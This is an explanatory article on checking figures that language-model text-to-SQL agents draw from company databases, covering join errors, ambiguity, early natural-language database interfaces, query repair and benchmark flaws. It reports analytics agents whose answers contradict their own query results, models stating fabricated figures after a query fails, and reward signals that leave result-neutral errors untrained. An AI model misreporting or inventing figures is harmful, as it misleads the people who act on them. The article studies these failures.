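# Checking the Figures AI Draws from Company Databases: Generated Queries, Data Lineage and the Errors Users Miss

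## How a question becomes a figure, and where it can go wrong

Companies keep records of sales, payments and customers in databases. An employee who wants a figure that no existing report contains, such as last month's revenue from one product, has usually had to ask an analyst to write a query in SQL, the standard database language. With a text-to-SQL system, the employee types the question in ordinary language and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) turns it into SQL. The system then returns the answer as a sentence containing the figure.

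An employee usually cannot tell from the system's answer whether the number is right. A common remedy is to show the query as well, so that anyone in doubt can check how the system arrived at the figure. This assumes that people who see the query will notice when it is wrong, which experiments can test.

The assumption began to matter in many more offices on September 10, 2026, when OpenAI added a Data agent to ChatGPT Work, its assistant for office tasks. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) describes the agent as connecting to company data in systems such as Snowflake, Google BigQuery and Amazon Redshift, answering questions "without writing queries", and letting users "review the evidence behind each finding". The post gives no accuracy figure, and Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing*, reported that OpenAI had published no accuracy benchmark for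 the product and that one of its managers described only an internal comparison with the company's own data tools. This does not show that the agent is inaccurate, and language models have become much better at such work. In *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, a November 2026 test by the software vendor Plotly, four models passed all 43 items of a data-analysis exam on which no model had earned an A before July. But a score on a fixed exam does not show how often an agent errs on one company's own tables and definitions. Without a benchmark, buyers have to measure that themselves or rely on employees to catch the errors in each answer.

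### Tables, queries and joins

A database stores its data in tables. Each row stands for one item, such as an order, and each column for one property of the item, such as its amount. The schema is the list of the tables and columns and how they connect. A small shop might have a table called `orders`:

| order_no | month | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | 100 |
| 2 | March | 200 |
| 3 | March | 60 |
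| 4 | April | 90 |

and another called `refunds`:

| order_no | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 |

The order number connects the two. The shop refunded 10 and later 15 on order 1, and the whole of order 3.

A query selects rows and computes something from them. This one adds up the March orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March';
```

`WHERE` keeps the three March rows. `SUM` is an aggregate, a function that reduces many rows to one value (counts and averages are others). The result is 360, the shop's gross revenue for March. Refunds on those orders come to 85, so net revenue is 275.

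The `refunds` table has no month column, so a query for the net figure must look up the order behind each refund to find its month. It does this with a join, an operation that pairs rows from two tables wherever they share a value, here the order number:

```sql
SELECT (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March')
     - (SELECT SUM(refunds.amount)
        FROM refunds JOIN orders ON refunds.order_no = orders.order_no
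        WHERE orders.month = 'March');
```

Suppose a manager types "What was revenue in March?" The system first decides which kind of revenue, which year and which orders the question refers to, then writes a query for that interpretation. The database runs the query and returns 275, and the language model writes, "Net revenue in March was 275." The database returns the same result every time it runs the same query on the same data. The language model is involved in interpreting the question, writing the query and wording the answer.

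Commercial products follow this path, often several times for one answer. In an example from ClickHouse (2026), a database company whose product connects to the Data agent, a question about average session length by country becomes a single query that averages within groups. For a vaguer request, such as what changed in signups last week, the agent lists the tables, checks the columns, samples a few rows, computes totals, compares them with the week before, and then looks more closely at whichever region seems off.

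### Six ways to a wrong figure

If a query names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message instead of a figure. In a silent error, the query runs and returns a plausible number that is wrong. Lee (2026) argues in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* that the first kind of failure is obvious and does little damage, while silent errors are the damaging ones.

A faulty join can produce one. Suppose the system tries to get net revenue with a single join and subtracts one sum from the other:

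```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount) - SUM(refunds.amount)
FROM orders JOIN refunds ON refunds.order_no = orders.order_no
WHERE orders.month = 'March';
```

The join yields these rows:

| order_no | order amount | refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |

Order 1 appears twice because it has two refunds, and order 2 is missing because it has none. The order amounts now add up to 260 instead of 360, and the query returns 175. Database engineers call the duplication of amounts a fan trap and the loss of rows a chasm trap, as *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) explains. If every order had exactly one refund, the same query would return the right figure, so a test on a small, tidy sample can easily miss the problem. A join that keeps orders without refunds restores order 2 but still counts order 1 twice, and the query then returns 375. An attentive manager might question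 that figure because it is more than gross revenue. Nothing about 175 looks odd, but query provenance, a record of the query and of the source rows behind its result, would show that order 1 was counted twice and order 2 was left out.

Faulty joins predate language models. Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023), in *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them*, surveyed five reporting tools and semantic layers. (A semantic layer is a set of business definitions, such as "net revenue", that staff write and review in advance and that software uses to build queries.) Two of the five chose which tables to join by rules hidden from the analyst, and so got a revenue total wrong. In the paper's example, a shop had sold goods worth 70, but Tableau, a widely used charting tool, reported 85 because it added up the price list and ignored the purchases. The correct total counts an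 item's price once for each purchase, so whether repetition in a join is an error depends on the question.

Other mistakes in the SQL have the same effect. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives examples from reporting at car dealers: a query that counts each line on a repair order as a separate order, or one that fails to exclude warranty work from what customers paid.

Even flawless SQL can return the wrong figure when a question is ambiguous. In this shop, "revenue" in March can mean gross revenue, which was 360, or net revenue, which was 275. If the system replies "Revenue in March was 360" without saying that it counted gross revenue, a manager who wanted the net figure gets one that is 85 too high. Lee built an agent that checks each phrase against the company's list of definitions. "Gross revenue" matches one definition, but plain "revenue" matches two, so the agent asks which one the user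 means. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe the internal tool from which OpenAI developed the Data agent. It also asks for clarification when a request is unclear, but if the user does not reply, it applies a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth. The tool summarises its assumptions next to the answer, so users can see the choice if they read the summary.

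Suppose the manager next asks for March revenue in the northern region. The shop stores no regions, so the question is unanswerable from its tables. A query that uses an invented `region` column would fail with an error message, but one that leaves the region out runs normally and returns 275, the total for the whole shop. The reply can then present that total as the northern region's revenue.

The data can also be wrong before anyone asks a question. Companies copy data into their reporting databases through pipelines, chains of programs that clean and combine it. If a pipeline loads order 2 twice, and the database does not require unique order numbers, the correct query returns 475 instead of 275. The error occurs before the query runs, so only data lineage, a record of how a table was built from earlier sources, could point to it. Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which an OpenAI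 employee asked why use of a product feature had dipped in December. The agent, which can search internal documents, traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on November 13, 2025 and had caused an undercount. A query of the old usage data alone would have shown the decline but not the reason for it.

An AI can also misreport a query's result when it writes the answer. For example, the query may return 275 for net revenue in March, but the reply gives the figure as 257 or says that 275 is the figure for April. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, looked for such errors in an internal analytics agent at the online marketplace Thumbtack. They asked it 50 business questions, three times in each of two configurations, and logged every step. The answer flatly contradicted the agent's own query results in 8 of 150 runs (5.3%) with the faster configuration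 and in 11 of 150 (7.3%) with the slower, more capable one. The lower count is weak evidence that the faster configuration reports results more accurately, because it gave up early on 73% of its runs and so had fewer chances to contradict itself.

Finally, a reply can contain a fabricated figure, which is a number that the language model wrote but no query or calculation produced. For example, the database might time out and the model might write "Net revenue in March was 310" anyway. Even the correct figure, 275, would be fabricated if the model had guessed it.

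Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, points out that wrong answers from such systems are plausible in size and have the same format and confident phrasing as right ones. A system that is right 85% of the time but cannot indicate which answers are right, Wu writes, has removed the analyst without removing the uncertainty. The shop's manager is in that position, because a reply giving 275 would be worded no differently from one giving 175, 310 or 475.

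### The argument for showing the query

Vendors show the query to give the user something more to go on. Xu and colleagues, for example, write that their agent links each answer to the underlying results so that users can "verify every step of the analysis". For a user to catch a wrong figure by this route, five things have to be true:

1. Every figure in the answer came from a query.
2. The record on the screen is the record of the query that produced the figure.
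3. The record contains what a reader needs in order to judge the figure.
4. Readers can recognise a mismatch between the record and what they asked.
5. Readers look at the record.

The argument depends on all five, and it is strongest for the unstated choice of gross revenue. That query has one sum over `orders` and nothing about refunds, so a manager who knows a little SQL could spot the omission in seconds. The regional question is similar, because its query has no condition on region.

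Showing the query helps less with other errors. A fabricated figure has no query to show. The misstated 257 did not come from a query either, but a reader who sees the query result next to the sentence can still catch the error.

Matching the record to the figure is nearly trivial when a system runs one query per answer, but an agent that runs a dozen has to keep track of which query supplied which number. A user who doubts a figure cannot rely on asking again to recover the original query. At Thumbtack, Kolli and colleagues found that the more capable configuration changed the tables it used or its reading of the question between repetitions on 41 of the 50 questions, so the query from a second run may belong to a different calculation.

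A record that contains only the SQL would not reveal that order 2 was loaded twice, because the query behind the figure of 475 is correct. Xu and colleagues make the related observation that the pipeline code for OpenAI's own tables holds assumptions and business intent that never appear in SQL.

A reader needs to know both SQL and the business to recognise a mismatch. Real queries are also longer than the shop's. Xu and colleagues reproduce one that is more than 180 lines long and concede that it is hard to know whether it joins the right tables. Karayannidis argues that a careful reviewer would not catch a fan trap, because the code does what its writer intended and the fault lies in the level of detail at which it combines two tables. That seems too strong for the three-line query above, where a reviewer could easily think of an order with two refunds, but it is more believable for the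 pipelines of hundreds or thousands of steps that Karayannidis also discusses. Knowledge of the business matters when a query uses a table other than the company's official source. The more capable Thumbtack configuration did this in half of its 30 runs on finance questions, and in one of those runs its headline revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the expert's. The SQL shows which table was used, but only a reader who knows which table the finance team treats as official would notice the problem.

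Readers also have to open the record. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex*, the help page for the Data agent, tells users to check the source, time period, filters and metric definition before they rely on a result. But the launch post promised these users that they would not need to write queries or learn a new analytics tool. Some managers may be unable to read a query they could not have written, and others may not try because they turned to the agent to save time.

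## Early natural-language interfaces to databases

Long before language models existed, designers built database interfaces for users who could not read a query. From the 1960s onward, researchers wrote programs that used dictionaries and hand-written rules to translate English questions into database queries. These programs often could not translate a question, and they translated some questions wrongly without any sign of error. To address these problems, designers tried printing the program's interpretation, restating it in English, correcting the user's assumptions, or refusing to answer.

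### BASEBALL and LUNAR

In 1961, Green, Wolf and colleagues, in *Baseball*, described a program that answered English questions about one season of American League games. It looked up each word in a dictionary, grouped the words into phrases, and reduced the question to a specification list, which sets out the facts the question gives and the one it asks for. For the question "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list was:

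```
Place = ?
Team  = Red Sox
Month = July
Day   = 7
```

The program searched its records for games that matched every line of its list, and it printed the list with the answer. A questioner could read the list to catch errors the program had not detected. "Boston", for example, could mean the city or the Red Sox, and the program chose between them from the context. If it chose wrongly, the answer might still look ordinary, but the list would contain `Place = Boston` where the questioner had meant the team. The list was easy to read partly because BASEBALL accepted only simple questions, with a single clause and no "and", "not" or "most".

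BASEBALL printed any words it did not recognise and usually rejected questions it could not handle, so the user could rephrase them. If a search found no matching games, the program printed NO in reply to a yes/no question and NO DATA in reply to any other. The NO could mislead, because a user who asked whether the Red Sox beat the Yankees on July 7 would get the same answer whether the Red Sox lost or the teams did not play that day. Ambiguous questions were a harder problem. Green and colleagues knew of five meanings of "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" and thought that letting the computer question the user would probably be the most powerful improvement.

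LUNAR, a system for geologists, answered questions about chemical analyses of the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back from the moon. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, explains how it turned English into a formal query. A parser first worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence, using a dictionary of about 3,500 words. A set of rules then matched patterns in that structure and replaced each phrase with an expression in LUNAR's own query language. A request for all samples containing silicon became:

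```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
     (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The part before the colon goes through the samples one at a time. The condition after the colon keeps those that contain silicon, and the instruction after the semicolon prints their names. Every operator in the expression was also a small program, so LUNAR could run the expression directly against its table of 13,000 analyses. A geologist did not have to know the file names or mineral codes.

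According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, geologists put 111 questions to a preliminary version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971. Woods reports that LUNAR answered 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because the system could not parse or interpret them correctly. The geologists received no instructions about wording. But all the questions were about things in the database, and none involved comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet process, so the 78% does not show how it would have handled unanswerable questions. Vice adds that LUNAR had much more trouble with questions from non-geologists.

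How much LUNAR told a user about a failed question depended on the stage at which it failed. LUNAR pointed out an unknown word and let the user replace it. If it could parse a sentence but not interpret it, it identified the first phrase that had caused difficulty. If it could not parse the sentence, it reported only that parsing had failed. Woods explains that the parser tried many analyses, each of which got some distance through the sentence before failing. The analysis that got furthest had often gone wrong earlier, so the point where it stopped was a poor guide to the user's mistake.

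LUNAR also could not compare the plausibility of different interpretations. It relied on general preferences and on knowledge of which words could sensibly go together. Woods considers this adequate for a narrow subject like moon rocks, but gives an example from airline schedules in which a literal reading goes wrong: "List the departure time from Boston of every TWA flight to Chicago." Taken literally, this request covers every TWA flight to Chicago, including flights that never stop in Boston.

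### LADDER's semantic grammar

LUNAR's parser used the general categories of English grammar, such as noun and verb phrase. LADDER, which SRI International developed in the late 1970s for questions about US Navy ships, used a semantic grammar, whose categories are the kinds of things in the database. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) illustrates the method with a small grammar for questions about moon rocks. A question about a specimen consists of "which rock" or "which specimen", followed by either "contains" and a substance or "emits" and a kind of radiation. "Which rock contains magnesium" fits the grammar, and the category "substance" can direct the system to the right column. "Which rock contains light" does not fit, although an ordinary grammar would class both "light" and "magnesium" as nouns. The system can reject the question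 without searching the data.

When LIFER, the language component of LADDER, could not parse a question, it tried to correct the spelling. If that failed, it displayed the word where it had stopped and the kinds of word it would have accepted there. This gave users more information than LUNAR, which reported only that it could not parse a sentence.

The method was hard to extend because a grammar written for questions about ships could not handle questions about salaries. Hendrix and Lewis (1981), in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, noted that adapting such a system to a new database usually took considerable effort from a specially trained computer professional. Much of the research in the 1980s went into making interfaces easier to move between databases.

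### Restating the question and correcting its assumptions

A program that misreads a question and answers anyway gives the user no error message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention a system that was asked for "titles of employees in los angeles" and listed the state where each employee worked, because it read "in" as the postal code for Indiana. A user would notice that mistake at once, but would be less likely to notice a misreading if the answer were a single number.

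RENDEZVOUS, a 1970s IBM project, tackled this by asking users to confirm the query. Its designer, Edgar Codd, had invented the relational model, which organises data in tables and is the basis of SQL. When RENDEZVOUS could not interpret part of a question, it asked the user about that part, with a list of choices if necessary. Once it had a complete formal query, it restated the query in English and searched the database only after the user had agreed to the restatement. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a later system, TQA, with a similar module that translated the finished SQL back into English.

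It matters that the translation starts from the SQL, because a rephrasing of the user's own words will look right even when a later step has dropped a condition. The shop's query that left out the condition for the northern region translates back into English as "What was net revenue in March?", so the manager can see the omission without knowing any SQL. The restatement is less useful for the faulty join that returned 175. A short version would again be "net revenue in March", which hides the fault, and a version that explained how the query paired orders with refunds would be nearly as hard to follow as the SQL.

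Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP, built at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, dealt with questions that rest on a false assumption. Suppose a college keeps a table of grades and a table of the courses it taught each term, and someone asks how many students failed Logic in the spring. The query is simple:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM grades
WHERE course = 'Logic' AND term = 'Spring' AND grade = 'Fail';
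```

A query that counts the students who failed Logic in a given spring returns 0 if everyone passed, but also if the college did not teach Logic that spring. The reply "None" is literally true in both cases, but it misleads in the second, because anyone who asks how many students failed a course presumes that the course took place. The questioner may conclude that the class did well, even though the reply would also have been "None" if they had asked how many students passed.

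CO-OP treated a question as a set of linked conditions. When the whole query found nothing, the system ran parts of it separately to see which assumption had failed. Here it would check whether there was a course called Logic, whether the college had taught it in the spring, and whether any students had taken it. It could then reply that the college did not teach Logic that spring. LUNAR had a narrower check of this kind. It treated "the" as a requirement for exactly one matching object and notified the user if there was no such object. In an example from Androutsopoulos and colleagues, the commercial system Loqui was asked whether every person who worked on 20 projects also worked on a particular other project. It replied, "There is no such person," although "yes" would have been logically correct, since there were no such people and therefore no exceptions.

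A check like CO-OP's starts only when a query returns an empty result, so it would not run on the shop's query for the northern region, which returns 275. The check also depends on complete records. If a clerk has not yet entered the spring courses, the system will report that the college did not teach Logic even though it did.

### Why users could not tell what had failed

Androutsopoulos and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a question. In a linguistic failure, the database contains the answer but the system cannot process the wording. In a conceptual failure, the database has nothing on the subject. If a database holds no salaries, a user may keep rephrasing a question about pay, assuming that the program cannot process the wording. A user may also make the opposite mistake and give up on a question that the program could have answered in slightly different words.

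Users had trouble telling these cases apart because a rejection looked much the same in both. They also could not easily learn which English sentences a program accepted, because its limits followed no pattern that an English speaker would expect. MASQUE, a research system from Edinburgh, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". A user who had seen the first version work would expect the second to work too. SQL and on-screen forms do not have this problem, because SQL's rules are in its manual and a form shows every question it can take.

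Some systems gave the reason for rejecting a question, such as an unknown word, overly complex syntax or an unknown concept. To recognise an unknown concept, a program needs a description of what the data covers. MASQUE had a hierarchy of classes in which employees and clients were separate kinds of person, and rules for which class each relation accepted. Suppose the database records salaries only for employees, and a user asks, "What is the salary of each client?" The formal query requires someone who is both a client and an employee. Since the two classes do not overlap, the program can report the mismatch. Without this check, the query would return no results.

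Unreliable answers also affected what people were willing to ask. Tennant (1981), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, tested PLANES, a University of Illinois interface to a database of aircraft records. PLANES failed on about a third of even simple questions. Its users soon formed a low opinion of it and stopped trying harder questions, many of which it could have answered.

### Comparisons of English with SQL

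Users who had to learn what such a program could understand might have been as well off learning SQL. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (1985), by Jarke, Turner and colleagues at New York University, compared SQL with an English interface in people's actual work, using a balanced design with 87 tasks and 1,081 queries. SQL did better on a variety of measures, though English took less effort. People performed much worse with both languages than laboratory studies had suggested, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of real work and to generous grading in laboratories.

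In a laboratory experiment that Androutsopoulos and colleagues summarise, fifty-five people, ranging from novices to programmers, received training in SQL, a graphical interface and an English interface named Datatalker, and then used them to carry out queries. The experimenters counted and timed the successful queries. No interface was best overall, and on most queries people did about equally well with all three. English seemed to have an advantage when a query combined data from many tables or differed from those in the training. Counts of successful queries do not show how often people mistook a wrong answer for a right one. Another study in the survey, of the commercial product Intellect, concluded that English was effective for casual users who knew the database well and asked questions within a restricted subject. Such users are also well placed to notice an odd result.

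In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that English interfaces would be a standard option for database users by 1987. A decade later, Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still regarded these interfaces as research systems or curiosities.

### PRECISE: a guarantee in exchange for refusals

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, argued that an interface should almost never misread a question, because wrong answers destroy trust faster than refusals do. Their program, PRECISE, answered only questions that it could match to the database in full. They defined these as semantically tractable. In a simplified form, a question is semantically tractable if the program can divide it into tokens (single words or groups of words) that meet these conditions:

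- Every word belongs to exactly one token, apart from words such as "the" that add nothing to the query, and no token occurs twice.
- Each token matches a different element of the database, which may be a table, a column or a value.
- Each token that names a column pairs with a value that belongs in that column. Each token that names a table pairs with one of its columns or values. The grammar of the sentence must connect the members of each pair.
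- At least one token is a question word, such as "what" or "who".

A value can appear without its column. In "French restaurants", nobody needs to say that French is a cuisine.

Popescu and colleagues show the matching step on the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The table of jobs has three columns: description, platform and company. "System" matches the platform column and "Unix" is a platform, but "HP" could be either a platform or a company. PRECISE turns the choice into a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of pipes. Each of the three value tokens ("what", "HP" and "Unix") sends one unit towards a column, and each column admits only one unit. If HP takes the platform column, there is no column left for Unix, and only two units get through. If HP takes the company column, all three do. The largest flow therefore makes HP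 a company. PRECISE checks this result against the grammar of the sentence and writes the query:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM JOB
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix';
```

When PRECISE finds more than one valid matching and the resulting queries differ, it asks the user to choose. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", for example, "systems analyst" may be a job title, or "systems" may be a field of work and "analyst" the title.

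Popescu and colleagues proved that, for any semantically tractable question, PRECISE finds every valid matching and no invalid ones, so it neither misreads the question nor overlooks a second meaning. The proof takes as given the lexicon, which lists the words that can refer to each database element, and the parser's account of which words belong together, so a gap in the lexicon can still lead to a wrong answer. If the shop's lexicon linked "revenue" only to a column of net revenue, PRECISE would find a single matching and return 275 even to a manager who meant gross revenue.

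The researchers tested PRECISE on several hundred questions about three databases, using correct SQL that an expert had written for each question. It could answer 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about US geography, and it made no mistakes. Two rival systems, including Microsoft's English Query, sometimes gave wrong answers because they skipped parts of questions that they could not parse. *PRECISE on ATIS* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004) later reported 93.8% accuracy on a standard set of questions about air travel.

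However, PRECISE rejected almost a quarter of the geography questions. It rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because its lexicon did not contain the word "neighborhood", and a question about the population density of major cities because the database gave density only for states. In both cases, PRECISE prompted the user to rephrase the question, although no rephrasing could supply the missing city figures. Users therefore still could not tell a linguistic failure from a conceptual one. Some designers have nonetheless returned to this tradeoff. Wu likens PRECISE to a present-day system that rejects any question outside a fixed set of templates.

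### NaLIR: letting users choose the interpretation

In 2014, Li and Jagadish took the opposite approach in *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases*. Their system, NaLIR, accepted more complicated questions and asked users to check how it had interpreted them. In one example, the user asked for authors who had more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000. VLDB is both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR selected the conference and offered the journal as an alternative. It then offered English restatements of the whole question. Finally, it added the unstated condition that Bob's papers must also be from VLDB after 2000, which the user could remove. It offered at most five options for each doubtful point.

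Li and Jagadish tested NaLIR on 14 people who knew little or no SQL. Each person did three groups of tasks on a database of academic papers: one with NaLIR but no explanations or choices, one with the full system, and one with a faceted search website, where users narrow results by clicking on categories. The participants, who were fluent in Chinese and English, received the tasks in Chinese and wrote their questions in English, so they could not copy their wording from the instructions. They had three minutes for each task.

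| Interface | Tasks completed | Hard tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| NaLIR with explanations and choices | 88 of 98 | 20 of 30 |
| NaLIR without them | 64 of 98 | 15 of 32 |
| Faceted search | 56 of 98 | 18 of 33 |

The study also recorded whether participants noticed wrong answers. Without explanations, they noticed only 7 of the 32 failures that Li and Jagadish report in their text (their table implies 34), so they missed nearly four in five. In 5 of those 7 cases, they noticed because the result was empty. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were aggregates, which they had no way to verify. With explanations, 10 tasks failed, and participants accepted a wrong answer in 4 of them because the English restatement was ambiguous.

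These results support showing people an interpretation in plain language, which is different from showing them SQL. But the numbers are small, and everyone used the version without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Checking also took time. Successful hard tasks averaged 103 seconds with explanations and 51 without.

A user can choose the right interpretation only if it is on the list. All ten of the full system's failures arose when NaLIR rearranged the question's grammatical structure to fit the database, and for complex questions the five options did not always include the correct one. *DBPal* (2019) reports a much worse case of this problem in a later test on 57 questions about patients, where NaLIR got 11 right without user feedback and only 12 with perfect feedback. Most of the errors came from its parser, which handled incomplete sentences and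 strings of keywords poorly.

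## Generated queries that run but compute the wrong thing

A large language model is trained on so much text and code that it can write SQL for almost any wording, including the incomplete sentences that NaLIR's parser handled poorly. Users therefore see few rejections of the kind PRECISE gave. But the model also writes a query when it has misinterpreted the question or the database.

### How a language model writes SQL

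Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, describe a typical system in detail. It answers astronomers' questions from the database of ALeRCE, a Chilean-led project that classifies objects in alerts from a sky survey. The database has 25 tables and 304 columns, and the system works through a question in five steps:

1. **Schema linking.** The model reads a short description of every table and picks the ones it needs. A separate request for each chosen table then picks the columns.
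2. **Classification.** The model rates the question as simple, medium or hard, mainly by the number of tables and subqueries it requires.
3. **Planning.** For medium and hard questions, the model first writes a plan in ordinary language.
4. **Generation.** The model receives a prompt with its instructions, the schema of the chosen tables, the question, and any facts that the database lacks. It replies with a query.
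5. **Running and repair.** The database runs the query. If it returns an error or takes more than two minutes, the model gets one chance to fix the query.

Mistakes in the first step, linking the question to tables and columns, carry through to the last. They accounted for 41.6% of the errors in an early analysis of GPT-3.5 that Estévez and colleagues cite.

The extra facts in the fourth step can be wrong too. Astronomers number days in a continuous count, and one printed example gives the model 60173 as the number for August 17, 2024, but it is the number for August 17, 2023. A query with this number would run normally but search the wrong year.

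With Claude Opus 4.6, the system found exactly the right rows for 97% of simple questions, 44% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. The test had only ten medium and ten hard questions, so the higher score on hard questions than on medium ones means little.

### Why repair leaves silent errors

Suppose the shop's manager asks for net revenue in March, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March';
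```

The query fails because `orders` has no column called `total`. The model uses the error message to change `total` to `amount`, then runs the query again. This time the query returns 360, and the repair stops because there is no error message. But 360 is gross revenue and the manager wanted 275, so the query now returns the wrong figure without any warning.

Repaired queries are often correct. In the astronomy test, repair raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on simple questions from 84% to 94% when the model wrote its queries without planning. It also eliminated every error message except timeouts and one undefined column. It could not fix queries that ran but gave wrong results, because they produced no error message to trigger it.

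Other ways of preventing crashes have the same side effect. Chen, Song and Li (2026), in *TAHOE*, gave the model GPT-5.5 questions about large databases that run on Snowflake. The model could revise each query until Snowflake accepted it or a limit on attempts ran out. They then added 11 rules about Snowflake's syntax and 37 hints about meaning, all learned from other questions. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, tested the older GPT-4o on imitation banking and insurance databases with about 170 tables each, with and without information about the schema. The share of queries in each category follows from their published counts and rates:

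| Test | Help given | Did not run | Ran, wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 434 questions | Repair only | 10% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, 434 questions | Repair, rules and hints | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, 227 questions | None | 48% | 11% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, 227 questions | Schema information | 11% | 38% | 51% |

In both tests, providing the schema increased the number of right answers, but the number of wrong answers from queries that ran rose even more. Among GPT-4o's queries that ran, the share with the right result fell from 78% to 57%. Mishra and colleagues attribute this drop to selection. Without the schema, the model invented table and column names for the harder questions, so the queries that ran were mostly for easy ones. A successful run was therefore a weaker sign of a correct answer when the model had the schema, even though the schema did not make the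 model worse.

### When a wrong query passes the test

These studies count a result as right if it matches the result of a reference query that a person wrote as the correct translation of the question. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the two results match. Because the comparison uses one test database, a wrong query can produce a matching result by chance.

Suppose the question is "How many March orders had a refund?" The reference query counts each order once:

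```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT refunds.order_no)
FROM refunds JOIN orders ON refunds.order_no = orders.order_no
WHERE orders.month = 'March';
```

The generated query matches the reference query except that it uses `COUNT(*)`, so it counts refunds instead of refunded orders. In the shop's database, the reference query returns 2 and the generated query returns 3, because order 1 had two refunds. If the test database lacks order 1's second refund, both queries return 2 and the generated query passes the test.

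*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that looks for such cases by searching for a database on which two queries give different results, rather than comparing them on a fixed database. The program treats every value in the tables as an unknown, expresses what each query would return as logical formulas, and adds the condition that the results differ. It then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas. If one query selects rows with an `id` above 1 and the other selects rows with an `id` above 2, a single row with an `id` of 2 is enough to show the difference. SpotIt starts with tables of one row and goes up to five. Since its formulas only approximate some features of SQL, it then runs both queries on the database it has found to confirm that the results differ.

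Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. The systems' measured accuracy dropped by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and from first place to third. SpotIt usually took only seconds to find a database on which the generated query and the reference query returned different results.

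Wrong answers that had passed the original test account for less than half of this drop. When the researchers examined 50 of the CSC-SQL queries by hand, the generated query was at fault in only 26% of cases. In 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the others the reference query was wrong. If the sample is typical, real errors went undetected in about 3% of all BIRD questions because the results happened to match on the test database. That share is modest, but it covers only differences that show up in very small tables and in the SQL features that SpotIt supports.

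Luck also affects how models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many queries, and a program rewards those whose results match the reference. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, define the sensitivity of a reward *R* to an error *e* as

|average *R* for queries with *e* − average *R* for queries without *e*|

and prove that when this is zero, training does not systematically push the model away from the error. In their simulation, faulty joins that never changed the result were still in 20% of queries after 2,000 training steps, the same share as at the start. Errors in filter conditions, which usually did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. The simulated learner was only a pair of error rates, not a language model. Many of the joins in question are also merely slow. But a join that happens to do no harm on the training data may return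 a wrong figure on a company's own tables.

Mishra and colleagues propose to measure the problem with a "silent divergence" rate. A query diverges silently if it passes the ordinary test but either returns the same result as a deliberately wrong query or breaks a stated requirement on a second database. That database might contain missing values, for example, to test whether the query handles them properly.

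Their headline rates of 92% to 99% of passing queries, however, come from a simpler automatic version of the formal test. It flags nearly every query that returns the right rows but differs in its text from the reference. Two analysts can easily write different correct queries, so a flag is weak evidence of an error. The researchers tried the formal test on four questions and found no divergence. For one pair of questions, the issue was whether the query replaces missing amounts with zero before adding them up. SQL's `SUM` skips missing values anyway, so the two versions give different results only if every amount is missing.

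### From WikiSQL to enterprise databases

Benchmarks have become harder as systems have mastered the earlier ones. Mishra and colleagues give these sizes:

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Tables per database |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 80,654 | 1 |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181 | 5.1 |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 7.3 |
| Spider 2.0 | 2024 | 632 | 12.4 |

Queries in the WikiSQL benchmark needed no joins. Spider added joins and 200 databases on different subjects, and systems based on GPT-4 eventually scored above 91% on it. BIRD uses messier data and supplies background knowledge with its questions, such as which code stands for "female". Spider 2.0 is modeled on the work of company analysts and requires long queries in the SQL dialects of commercial products. The databases in its Snowflake version, Spider 2.0-Snow, average more than 800 columns.

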